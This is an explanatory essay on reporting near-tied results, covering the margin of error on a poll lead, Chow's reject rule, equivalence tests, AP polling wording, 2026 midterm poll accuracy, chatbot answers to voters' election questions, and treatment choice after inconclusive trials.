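# When AI systems should withhold a verdict on nearly tied judgments

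## How a near tie is measured and what can be said about it

People often ask AI systems to summarise many separate judgments in one statement. A chatbot may have to say what a poll found, whether a hotel's reviews are good on the whole, or whether the evidence supports a rumour. Developers also use AI models to pick the better of two answers, many thousands of times, and then train new models on the picks. Usually one side is well ahead and the statement is easy to make.

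A *near tie* is a result in which the gap between the leading options is small compared with the uncertainty about that gap. A *verdict* is a statement that one option wins, leads or is right. To *withhold* a verdict is to report the numbers without naming a winner, and to say why. A verdict on a near tie may present a chance difference as a real one, or hide the fact that people disagree. But withholding a verdict usually leaves somebody without an answer they wanted.

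Most of the arithmetic comes from opinion polling. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen people how they will vote, and 48% choose candidate A, 46% choose candidate B, and 6% want someone else or have not decided. The question is whether this result shows that A is ahead.

### The margin of error on a lead

The *margin of error* normally reported for such a poll is 3.1 percentage points. It measures how far sampling alone is likely to move an estimate, usually at 95% confidence. If the pollster repeated the poll with fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 would put A's share within 3.1 points of its true value.

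The 3.1-point margin of error applies to A's share alone, so it is the wrong figure for judging whether the 2-point lead is a tie. The lead is the difference between two shares, which vary from sample to sample, mostly in opposite directions. If the sample contains twenty too many A voters, most of them take the place of B voters. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, explains in StatsChat's *Ok, but it matters in theory* (2015) that a vote added to one side comes off the other, so it changes the lead by two.

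Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, get the error of the lead with a trick that fits in one spreadsheet column. Score every A voter +1, every B voter −1 and everyone else 0. In the imaginary poll that makes 480 plus-ones, 460 minus-ones and 60 zeros. The average score is 0.02, which is the lead. The average of the squared scores is 0.94, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of the column is the average square minus the square of the average, or 0.94 − 0.0004 = 0.9396. Dividing by the number of respondents and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the lead:

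standard error of the lead = √[(pA + pB − (pA − pB)²) / n] = √(0.9396 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

Here pA and pB are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. The standard error is about 3.1 points, which matches the margin of error on one share only by coincidence. Multiplying it by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives a margin of error of 6.0 points on A's lead. A could reasonably be anywhere from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead.

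Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* says that the margin on a lead is generally about twice the margin on one share. This shortcut works well when two candidates take nearly all the vote, but it can mislead in a crowded field. Le and colleagues cite a December 2011 Gallup poll of Republican voters that put Newt Gingrich on 29% and Mitt Romney on 24%, with a margin of 4 points. If that margin means roughly 600 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 5.8 points on the gap, so Gingrich's 5-point lead fell just short. Comparing the lead with the 4-point margin would wrongly make it look clear, while doubling the margin to 8 points sets too strict a test, which even a 7-point lead would fail despite comfortably clearing 5.8.

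Real polls are more complicated than simple random samples. Pollsters weight their respondents, counting some people more heavily to make up for hard-to-reach groups, and this widens the margin of error. The column of plus-ones and minus-ones still works, but statistical software has to compute its standard error from the survey's design.

### The chance that A is ahead

A lead that fails the 95% test is still some evidence of who is ahead. A two-point lead is 0.65 standard errors above zero, and about 74% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.65 standard errors above its mean. A therefore has about a 74% chance of really being ahead, if we count only sampling error and assume no earlier knowledge of the race.

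During the 2004 presidential race, Washington Monthly's *MARGIN OF ERROR* argued that newspapers should print the probability that the leading candidate is ahead. A newspaper had called a poll with Kerry on 49% and Bush on 47% a statistical tie, but the column calculated a 75% probability that Kerry was ahead. It objected to treating 95% as a magic cutoff. The evidence grows smoothly as the lead grows, and calling the result a tie discards most of that evidence.

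The complaint is fair, but the 74% rests on more than the poll. The poll directly gives the chance of seeing such a lead if the race were level. Turning that into the chance that A leads requires a *prior*, a statement of what people believed before the poll came in. According to Lumley, it is harmless to ignore the prior if nobody had strong reasons to favour one value over another inside the margin of error, or to think values outside it much more likely. A flat prior, which treats all leads as equally likely beforehand, is then a decent approximation.

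People often have evidence beyond the new poll. Suppose earlier polls and other evidence had put B ahead by 3 points, give or take 3. Combining that with the new poll, in which A leads, gives A roughly a 40% chance of being ahead.

How many people would the pollster have to ask before a 2-point lead cleared the 95% test? Setting the margin on the lead equal to 2 points and solving for n gives 0.9396 × (1.96 / 0.02)², which is about 9,000. Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so cutting the margin to a third takes nine times the interviews. At that size, if the lead stayed at 2 points, A's chance of being ahead would be 97.5%. (It is not 95%, because the test leaves 2.5% in each tail and only one of the tails has B in front.)

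### Four reasons for a close result

Collecting more data helps only when a result is close because there were too few interviews, which is the case considered so far. A result can also be close because the measurement is biased, the options are equally good, or the people judging really disagree.

Biased measurement in a poll might mean that one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer the phone, or that the pollster has guessed wrong about who will vote. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level American races between 1998 and 2014 with the election results. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 points, around double what the usual margins of error imply. Polls of the same race also tended to share a bias, which averaged about 2 points in one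 direction or the other. A 2-point bias in one candidate's share means an opposite bias in the other's, so it changes the lead by 4 points, which is more than A's 2-point lead.

If biases of that size follow a bell curve centered on zero, A's chance of being ahead falls from 74% to about 63%. With sampling error alone, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 9,000 interviews would raise A's chance from 74% to 97.5%. With the bias included, it rises only from 63% to about 65%. The pollster learns almost nothing more about who is ahead because the extra interviews use the same faulty procedure. A different procedure, or a comparison with some known truth, would help.

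This finding has become a rule of thumb that the real margin of error is about double the reported one. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) gives readers that advice and warns that polls may not be precise enough to call a close race. The rule is better than nothing as a rough correction, but it can't be right in general, because bias does not shrink as samples grow. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the finding, pointed out that huge online panels with tiny margins of error often miss by more than small, careful surveys. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that doubling the margin was a convenient summary but a problematic general rule.

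Options of equal quality also give close results. Voters who see no difference between A and B will split about evenly, as will people comparing two equally good translations of a sentence. In such cases, more data narrows the estimated difference around zero, which is useful but won't reveal a winner.

In a *real split*, the people judging disagree in a lasting way, and more data confirms the disagreement, as when half the reviewers love a film and half can't stand it. Whether a larger sample can produce a verdict depends on what the verdict is about. In an election, the larger camp wins by definition, so enough reliable data will identify the winner. A 51 to 49 count of film reviewers establishes which camp is larger but provides very little evidence about whether the film is good.

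Vote counts alone can't show whether people are really split or the two options are equally good. A 48 to 46 result could come from a town where everyone is indifferent and picks at random, or from one divided between two firmly committed groups. A pollster could tell the towns apart by asking the same people again a month later. About half would switch in the indifferent town, but hardly anyone would in the divided one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for data labelled by human annotators, similarly models differences in what people believe the right label is separately from inconsistency in how each person expresses that belief.

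Ratings on a scale reveal more, provided that someone examines the individual ratings as well as the average. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2023) examines concreteness ratings for thousands of English words, with 25 people rating each word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). An average of 3 could mean that everybody chose 3, or that the ones and fives cancelled out. Raters agreed at the ends of the scale and disagreed in the middle. When the researchers grouped the individual ratings for words with mid-scale averages, they found several distinct patterns of disagreement. They advise other researchers to filter or refine such words before using them.

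The share of disagreement that is genuine rather than error varies with the task, but it is often larger than people assume. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) describes an experiment in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people per item how far one sentence followed from another. The disagreements were reproducible, which careless mistakes would not be. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two datasets where people compared AI answers. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

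The same division applies to evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) separates claims with insufficient evidence from claims with conflicting evidence. Searching for more documents may fix insufficient evidence, but it does not resolve a conflict, because nothing was missing.

### What a report can say

Whoever has to report the imaginary poll, human or machine, has five options.

- **Name the leader.** "A leads B, 48% to 46%." This is true of the 1,000 people in the sample. Most readers will take it as a statement about all voters, and for that the support is weak.
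- **Give the probability.** "A has about a 74% chance of being ahead, counting sampling error only." It keeps the most information, but the last four words are doing a lot of work and they are the first thing that a summary will drop.
- **Report the split.** "Voters divide almost evenly, 48% to 46%." This suits questions where the division is the news. It implies that the near-evenness is itself well established, which with a 6-point margin it isn't quite.
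- **Withhold a verdict.** "The poll does not show who is ahead. A's 2-point lead is well inside the 6-point margin on the lead."
- **Collect more data** and report later. This makes sense if the problem is a small sample and the answer can wait.

News organisations have house rules about what wording to use for a lead of a given size. The choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and this tradeoff has a simple mathematical form.

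### Chow's rule

The form goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that recognise printed characters and wanted them to be able to reject smudged ones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it in modern terms. A wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1, a right verdict carries none, and withholding carries a penalty c between 0 and 0.5.

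If a verdict has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Withholding costs c every time. So giving the verdict is the better choice when 1 − p is smaller than c, or in other words when p is greater than 1 − c. (At exactly 1 − c the two cost the same, and it doesn't matter which a system does.)

With c = 0.2 the bar is 80%, and A's 74% falls short. Naming A would bring an average loss of 0.26, against 0.20 for withholding. With c = 0.3 the bar drops to 70%, and the rule favours naming A, even though the poll is the same. A news site that can run the story tomorrow might accept the low c. A campaign that must decide tonight where to send its volunteers has a higher c, because withholding would waste the evening. If c rises above 0.5, the rule never withholds between two options, because the likelier one always has at least an even chance.

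The pollster can use the same calculation to decide whether to collect more data. Suppose c is still 0.2 and the pollster could poll another 1,000 people before deciding. Counting sampling error only, there is about a 43% chance that the two polls together will still leave the probability below the bar. But the expected loss falls from 0.20 to about 0.13, so the second poll is worth buying if its price is less than about 7% of the loss from a wrong verdict.

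In practice, the hard part is setting c, because few people can say how much worse a wrong verdict is than none. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this problem. A designer can fix the *coverage*, the share of cases in which the system gives a verdict, and then minimize the error rate. The designer can also fix the error rate that people will tolerate and maximize coverage.

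Raising the confidence a system needs before it gives a verdict reduces its errors, but also its coverage, the share of cases it answers. Suppose a system faces 100 polls, and its best guess is 95% likely to be right in 40 of them, 80% likely in 30 and 60% likely in the other 30. If it always answers, it should expect 20 errors. With a threshold of 70%, it answers 70 times and should expect 8 errors, about 11% of its verdicts. With a threshold of 90%, it answers 40 times and should expect 2. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) recommends plotting this trade-off as a curve. The curve is far more informative than a single accuracy figure, because a system can raise its accuracy by refusing every difficult case.

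The calculations above also assume *calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches how often statements made with that confidence are true. Claims called "80% likely", for example, should be true 80% of the time. Election polls are poorly calibrated. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only 73% for Senate polls, 74% for governors' races and 88% for presidential polls. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris examined the lead instead of the share in 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, when only 5% should have.

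Such errors carry over into Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when its input probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes of answer. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. This helps in clear cases but not much in near ties. Adding polling bias back into the imaginary poll lowers A's 74% to 63%, so the rule now withholds at c = 0.3 as well.

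Better calibration would not solve every problem, because Chow's rule uses only a confidence score. As Xu argues, a judge can be confident in one direction even when the same file contains strong evidence for the other. The score does not show this conflict, so a system that should report such conflicts has to check for them separately.

### Why "no clear winner" does not mean "equal"

If the pollster withholds a verdict, it would still be a mistake to report that A and B are level. The poll is as consistent with A leading by 4 points as it is with a tie, because both are 2 points from the measured lead.

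Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, but researchers still often do. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant result treated it as a sign that there was no effect, and only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect exists and the study failed to find it. A language model trained on such articles is exposed to many examples of this mistake.

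No ordinary statistical test can show that a gap is exactly zero, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, but an *equivalence test* can show that it is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes the smallest gap that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap that large in A's favour and a gap that large in B's favour. If the data rule out both, the options are equivalent for practical purposes. A quick way to do both tests at once is to check whether the 90% interval for the gap lies wholly between those two limits. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

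Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, shows how much this adds, using invented heart rates for red deer. Halsey treats a difference under 10 beats a minute as meaningless and compares two scenarios. The ordinary test can't distinguish them, because it finds no significant difference in either and gives the same p-value of 0.245. In one scenario the data exclude a gap of 10 beats in either direction, so the heart rates are equivalent. In the other they exclude it in only one direction, so the researcher needs more data.

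The same method can be applied to A and B, treating a gap under 3 points as too small to matter. The 90% interval for A's lead runs from about −3 to +7. It includes zero and extends far outside the limits, so the poll shows neither a lead nor equivalence. If a poll of 10,000 people had given A a 1-point lead, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.6, and the pollster could report that the two are practically level. With 30,000 people and a 2-point lead, it would run from 1.1 to 2.9. A would then be ahead beyond reasonable doubt, but by too little to matter, which is an ordinary result in large samples.

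The conclusion depends on setting the limits at 3 points. With limits of 8 points, the original poll would have "shown" equivalence, so researchers have to set the limits before the data come in. Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists for choosing them, and that researchers should state and justify their choice openly. The choice depends on what people will do with the answer. A company testing two package designs may well not care about a 3-point difference. In the election, the smallest gap that matters is one vote, and no poll can show that A and B are equal to within one vote.

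## Pre-election polls with a lead inside the margin of error

Three days before the US midterms of November 2026, ActiVote's *Brown Edges Ahead of Husted in Ohio Senate Race* (2026) reported a poll of 400 likely voters that put the Democrat Sherrod Brown on 50.2% and the Republican Jon Husted on 49.8%. The gap of 0.4 points amounts to fewer than two respondents. ActiVote, a polling company, gave a margin of error of 4.9 points on each share, or almost 10 points on the lead. Counting only sampling error, Brown had about a 53% chance of being ahead.

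ActiVote added that the lead had "changed hands", because Husted had been 0.4 points ahead in its previous poll. Changes in a lead between polls are even harder to measure than the lead itself. Pew Research Center gives the example of a Republican whose lead grows from 5 points to 8 between two polls, each with a 3-point margin of error on a single candidate's share. The margin of error on that 3-point change is 8 points. For two polls of 400 people, it would be about 14 points, whereas the change in Ohio was 0.8 points.

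### The Associated Press rule

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, has a rule for deciding when a poll has a leader. Adams, in *Polls Are Ever-Important*, reports the version that AP's polling editor, Emily Swanson, taught to a group of journalists:

- If the lead is more than twice the margin of error, the poll shows one candidate leading.
- If the lead is at least equal to the margin but no more than twice as large, that candidate is "apparently leading" or "slightly ahead".
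- If the lead is smaller than the margin, the race is close or "about even".

The rule uses the margin of error that pollsters publish for a single candidate's share, so a reporter can apply it without calculating anything. The top step doubles that margin to roughly allow for the larger error on a lead. The imaginary poll with A on 48% and B on 46% has a 2-point lead and a 3.1-point margin, so A and B are "about even" under the rule, as are Brown and Husted.

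An older entry in the AP Stylebook, the agency's manual for its writers, has the same three steps and also advises reporters to round poll results to the nearest whole point, because decimals imply more precision than sampling can provide. Rounding would have turned the Ohio poll into 50% to 50%, leaving no lead to report in a headline. The entry also cautions that a poll can't show that a candidate will win, however wide the gap.

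AP bans the phrase "statistical dead heat", which it considers inaccurate if there is any difference between the candidates. If a poll finds them tied, the reporter should say that they are tied. This objection concerns the sample, in which one candidate did get more support than the other. A better objection is that "dead heat" suggests the candidates are equal, when the poll shows only that there is no clear winner.

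Calling a race "about even" also claims more than the poll shows, though to a lesser degree. In the last week of October 2026, a YouGov poll had the Democrat Adam Hamilton ahead by 1 point in the Kansas Senate race, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. He won by 5.4 points. "About even" would have been a fair description of the poll, but the race was not that close. "The poll does not show who is ahead" is a narrower claim that would still have been correct after the result.

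Pew Research Center treats any lead smaller than roughly twice the printed margin as too close to call. Under that rule, a 5-point lead with a 3-point margin is too close to call, while AP would let a reporter write "slightly ahead". The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets no threshold. Before the 2024 US presidential election, it described polls as an approximate picture of where things stand, which may not show who is ahead in a very close election (AAPOR, 2024). That is sound advice for readers, but it doesn't help an editor decide how to describe a 4-point lead.

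### The case against "statistical tie"

Just before the 2016 Iowa caucuses, a Des Moines Register poll of 602 likely Democratic caucus-goers had Hillary Clinton on 45% and Bernie Sanders on 42%. The margin of error was 4 points, and the Washington Post reported a statistical tie. Flathead Memo (2016), a political blog, objected that a true tie would be 45–45 or 42–42, and that a 3-point lead in this poll meant Clinton was 77% likely to be ahead. It proposed that the Post print the lead, the margin of error and the 77% likelihood together.

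The blog took its argument from Kevin Drum, whose 2004 Washington Monthly column favoured printing probabilities. Drum repeated the argument in 2008 and also complained that reporters were comparing leads with the margin of error for a single candidate's share.

In 2008, a Pew poll of 2,414 registered voters had Barack Obama 3 points ahead of John McCain, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each candidate's share. Drum put the probability that Obama was ahead at 93%. Under Pew's own test, the race was too close to call because the lead was smaller than 4 points.

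AP's middle step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When two candidates share nearly all the vote, one whose lead equals the published margin of error has about an 84% chance of actually being ahead. "About even" therefore covers chances from 50% to about 84%. It describes both Brown's 53% and Clinton's 77%, although a campaign deciding where to spend its last week of advertising would treat them very differently.

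### Errors beyond sampling

The main reply to Drum is that these probabilities include only sampling error. Doubling the error, in line with what Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found, lowers A's chance from 74% to 63%, Clinton's from 77% to 64%, and Obama's from 93% to 77%.

The same correction can be applied to AP's steps. The figures below assume two candidates with nearly all the vote, no earlier knowledge of the race, and errors equally likely to favour either side.

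| Lead, as a multiple of the printed margin | AP wording | Chance of being ahead, sampling error only | Chance with the error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about even | 69% | 60% |
| 1 | slightly ahead (lower limit) | 84% | 69% |
| 1.5 | slightly ahead | 93% | 77% |
| 2 | slightly ahead (upper limit) | 97.5% | 84% |
| 3 | leading | 99.8% | 93% |

After the correction for non-sampling error, a candidate whom AP would describe as "leading" may have little more than an 84% chance of being ahead. The rule therefore looks fairly relaxed, although it would look strict if sampling were the only source of error.

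But the reply doesn't justify the term "statistical tie". A 63% chance is still better than even, and Drum's argument for printing a probability applies equally well to the lower number. The reply does show that the probability depends on an assumption about bias, which the poll itself can't supply.

Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five national pollsters with the results of six Senate races in the 2026 midterms that the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, had rated as toss-ups. Democrats won all six. Four of the pollsters (the New York Times with Siena, AtlasIntel, YouGov and InsiderAdvantage) conducted 21 of the polls. Under the AP rule, a candidate is "leading" in 5 of these polls and "slightly ahead" in 7, and the race is "about even" in 9.

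All 12 polls with a verdict had the eventual winner in front. Two of the 9 "about even" polls had the loser in front, InsiderAdvantage's polls in Iowa and Kansas. On this evidence, the rule withheld a verdict on the right polls.

AtlasIntel's last Texas poll had the Democrat James Talarico ahead of Ken Paxton by 5.9 points with a margin of error of 2, well inside AP's top category. Talarico won by 12.1 points, so the poll had the right leader but missed by 6.2 points. An equal miss in the other direction would have given Paxton a narrow win. Four of the 21 polls missed by more than twice their printed margin, when sampling error alone would produce about one. Two of the four, both by InsiderAdvantage, were taken two or three weeks before the vote, so some voters may have changed their minds. Emerson, the fifth pollster, missed by 7.15 points on average.

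### Averages of several polls

Combining polls, like interviewing more people, reduces sampling error but not a bias that the polls share. Suppose five pollsters each interview 1,000 people and together find A ahead by the same 2 points. A's chance of being ahead rises from 74% to 93% if sampling is the only error, but only from 63% to about 64% if the polls share a bias of the usual size.

Shared bias was clear in the 2026 polls. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, compared polling averages from the last three weeks with results in races where at least 95% of the vote was in. Democrats beat their averages by 3.5 points overall, and outperformed them in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the direction of each miss were an independent coin toss, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 230 elections.

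Morris attributes most of the error to turnout. Pollsters had reached roughly the right mix of people but misjudged which of them would vote, and the models that relied most on people's past voting seem to have done worst. Averaging polls can't remove an error that most of them share. No one could have safely used recent elections to correct for it in advance, because polls had not underestimated Democrats overall since 2012.

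In most races, polling bias affected the predicted margin but not the predicted winner. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded that the polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, lists two exceptions, the races for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina, in which the final RealClearPolling average had the wrong candidate ahead.

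An average also depends on which polls go into it. One website's average for the Maine Senate race, made from the three most recent polls it had on 1 November, put the Democrat Troy Jackson 0.7 points ahead of Susan Collins. The final polls from the New York Times and Siena, AtlasIntel and YouGov had Jackson ahead by 6, 9.1 and 5 points, an average of 6.7. Jackson won by about 6.2. Both averages used three polls, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the 6-point gap between them. The polls also differed in their methods and dates.

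A writer can adequately qualify a polling average in half a sentence. On the morning of the election, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Brown's chances of beating Husted* that Brown led by about three points in the closing Ohio averages, although the latest individual surveys were consistent with a win for either candidate.

### What chatbots told voters

The Maine average appeared on Voting Monitor, a website that tracks how AI chatbots answer voters' questions. Alaska News built the site because each chatbot answer goes to one person and leaves no public record, according to its article *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026). The article also cites an October survey in which 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for election information. Four in ten of those, or about 3% of adults, wanted suggestions about how to vote.

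Almost every day from September, Voting Monitor asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questions, using eight models. It posed as an undecided voter, named the race and the issue the voter cared about most, and usually added a priority, such as tightening border enforcement. Then it asked which candidate's record and positions best matched that priority. The candidates appeared in random order, and some chatbots replied with a single letter.

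Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* compares the chatbots' picks with the polls. The last column here adds the election results.

| Senate race | Poll average | Chatbot picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Peltola (D) +1.2 | Sullivan (R) +12 | Peltola +4.3 |
| Maine | Jackson (D) +0.7 | Collins (R) +12 | Jackson +6.2 |
| Iowa | Hinson (R) +1.0 | Hinson +11 | Turek (D) +4.2 |
| Ohio | Brown (D) +4.6 | Brown +23 | Brown +5.0 |

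In 7 of the 8 races with polls, the chatbots' picks were more one-sided than the polls by more than two points. Voting Monitor concludes that chatbots "make races look less close".

Voting Monitor's results don't support that conclusion, because it asked chatbots which candidate fits a voter's priority. It did not test how they summarise polls, and a chatbot that names Collins is not describing how close the race is. For the same reason, the picks in Alaska, Maine and Iowa were not failed predictions.

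The size of a chatbot "lead" also depends on which questions are asked. In Voting Monitor's *Maine Senate Race 2026*, all four chatbots named Collins every time on federal taxes and public safety, and named Jackson at least 98% of the time on school funding. Adding a second question about schools would have shrunk Collins's 12-point lead without any chatbot changing its answers.

The breakdown does contain some near ties between chatbots. In Voting Monitor's *Alaska Senate Race 2026*, on the cost of living, ChatGPT named Mary Peltola 94% of the time and Claude 87%, while Gemini named Dan Sullivan 93% of the time and Grok 100%. Each chatbot was consistent, but they split two against two. Across the six Senate races that Alaska News followed, the four agreed on the cost of living only about one time in five. A voter who asked one of them got a name, or possibly just a letter, with no hint that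 another chatbot would have named the opponent. Developers' rules for political answers may affect how readily a chatbot names anyone, and so may giving it a list of candidates to choose from.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 write and check Voting Monitor's daily findings, which include a few examples of models summarising close polls. The finding for Maine on 2 November gave the poll shares, 48.3% and 47.6%, and named no leader in the polls. A headline about Alaska on 28 October was less careful and listed "betting markets and polls for Peltola". Her lead in the site's average was 1.2 points a few days later, but the margin of error on the lead would be about 3.5 points even if the three polls behind such an average had 1,000 respondents each.

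A few headlines can't replace a test. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms and found incomplete and inconsistent answers, but its questions were about how to take part in voting. Testing poll summaries would be fairly easy. Researchers could give a model invented polls with leads from 0 to 10 points and samples of different sizes, ask who is ahead, and compare the wording of each answer with the probability, given the poll, that the leading candidate is really ahead. Swapping the party labels would show whether the model treats a 2-point Democratic lead and a 2-point Republican lead alike.

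### What the results can show

Alaska certified its result on 23 November. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) gives Peltola 144,486 votes (50.1%) and Sullivan 131,965 (45.8%). The state pays for a recount only if the candidates are within 20 votes or 0.5% of each other, and Peltola won by 12,521 votes, or 4.3 percentage points. Iowa certified its results on 24 November (River Cities' Reader, *Iowa State Board of Canvassers Certifies 2026 Midterm Election Results*, 2026), and Ohio certified its results on 4 December. The margins given here for Iowa, Maine and Ohio come from the NBC News count of 24 November that Stevenson used.

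Vote counts can contain errors too. The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026) describes a race for the Ohio House in which a recount added more than 2,500 missing votes and changed the winner. AAPOR advises waiting for the full count before judging the polls, and anyone who judged polls of that district by the initial count would have compared them with the wrong result.

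Peltola's win does not show that a newspaper would have been right to call her the leader based on an average poll lead of 1.2 points. Suppose one forecaster had given her a 60% chance and another 95%. Her win is only weak evidence for the second forecast over the first, because it was about 1.6 times as likely under the second. A defeat would have been stronger evidence for the first, under which it was 8 times as likely, but it would not have refuted the second, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

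Checking calibration requires many cases. If candidates given a 74% chance actually won 63% of the time, even a 50% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 60 independent races. Races held on the same day are not independent, because their polls share a bias. Democrats won all six toss-ups in 2026. The chance of that would be 1 in 64 if the races were independent coin tosses, but a single polling error shared by all six could also produce it.

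ActiVote's headline named the right candidate, since Brown won Ohio by 5 points. But ActiVote's previous poll, less than two weeks earlier, had Husted ahead by the same 0.4 points, so one of the two polls was bound to have the winner ahead.

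## Choosing a treatment after an inconclusive trial

A doctor with a sick patient has to prescribe something even if the trial that compared the treatments was inconclusive, whereas a newspaper can simply report that a poll does not show who is ahead.

Suppose a trial assigns 200 patients at random, half to treatment A and half to treatment B. On A, 55 of the 100 patients recover, and on B 50 of the 100 do. The two groups contain different people, so an extra recovery on A takes nothing away from B. The standard error of the gap therefore comes from adding the variances of the two groups:

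√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.071

The margin of error on the 5-point gap is about 14 points, so A could be anywhere from 9 points worse than B to 19 points better. With flat priors on both recovery rates, A has about a 76% chance of being the better treatment.

Under Chow's rule, with a penalty of 0.2 for withholding, a 76% chance that A is better is too low for a verdict. But if B is the usual treatment, a doctor who waits for proof keeps prescribing B, which has only a 24% chance of being better.

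### Claxton's argument

Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that statistical significance should play no part in deciding which treatment a health service adopts. The service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, which is the average health gain minus the health the same money could have bought elsewhere. Uncertainty about the estimate matters for a separate decision, whether to pay for more research.

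The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* argues that the service has to use one of the treatments now, that the two possible errors are equally bad, and that it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice. A patient who stays ill is equally badly off whether the doctor wrongly kept B or wrongly switched to A.

If A and B cost the same and have similar side effects, the choice depends on recoveries. With flat priors, the imaginary trial gives A an expected advantage of 4.9 recoveries per 100 patients. A could still be the worse treatment, but the expected loss from choosing it, compared with choosing the better treatment, is about 1 recovery per 100 patients. The expected loss from choosing B is 5.9.

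That loss of 1 recovery per 100 is also the most that further research could be worth, because perfect knowledge would remove it and nothing more. For 10,000 future patients, it comes to about 100 recoveries. A real trial would provide only part of this. Repeating the trial with 200 new patients would have about a 16% chance of reversing the choice, and would gain about 0.4 recoveries per 100 later patients on average. It would also put 100 people on B, at an expected cost of about 5 recoveries. Leaving money aside, the second trial is worth running if more than about 1,200 later patients stand to benefit. (A developer can use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to ask an AI model the same question a few more times.)

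Health bodies have taken up this approach. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a University of York case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of research, cites two pilot studies and a Decision Support Unit funded by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, likewise recommends making decisions by weighing costs and benefits, taking uncertainty into account, without a significance test.

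### Regret

The 76% and the 4.9 recoveries both depend on a prior, and people often have no prior they could defend. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied how to choose treatments without one.

*Regret* is the loss from having picked the worse option. If 60% of patients recover on A and 50% on B, giving everyone B has a regret of 10 percentage points and giving everyone A has none. Before the trial, a rule for choosing between treatments has an *expected regret*, which is the true gap in recovery rates multiplied by the chance that the results will lead the rule to pick the worse treatment. The *minimax-regret* rule is the one whose largest possible expected regret is smallest.

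The table compares two rules for a trial with 100 patients per treatment. The first is to choose whichever treatment did better. The second is to adopt the new treatment only if it beats the old one in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The figures assume that recovery rates are near 50% and that the new treatment really is better.

| True gap | Picking the leader: chance of error | Expected regret | 5% test: chance of error | Expected regret |
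|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 0.4 points | 93% | 0.9 points |
| 5 points | 24% | 1.2 points | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 10 points | 8% | 0.8 points | 58% | 5.8 points |
| 20 points | 0.2% | 0.04 points | 11% | 2.2 points |

Picking the leader often selects the worse treatment when the gap is small, but then it loses little, and it almost never does so when the gap is large. Its expected regret is highest, at 1.2 points, when the gap is about 5 points. This agrees with the exact figure of about 0.012 in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025). The test has a much higher worst-case regret because it misses a 10-point improvement more than half the time.

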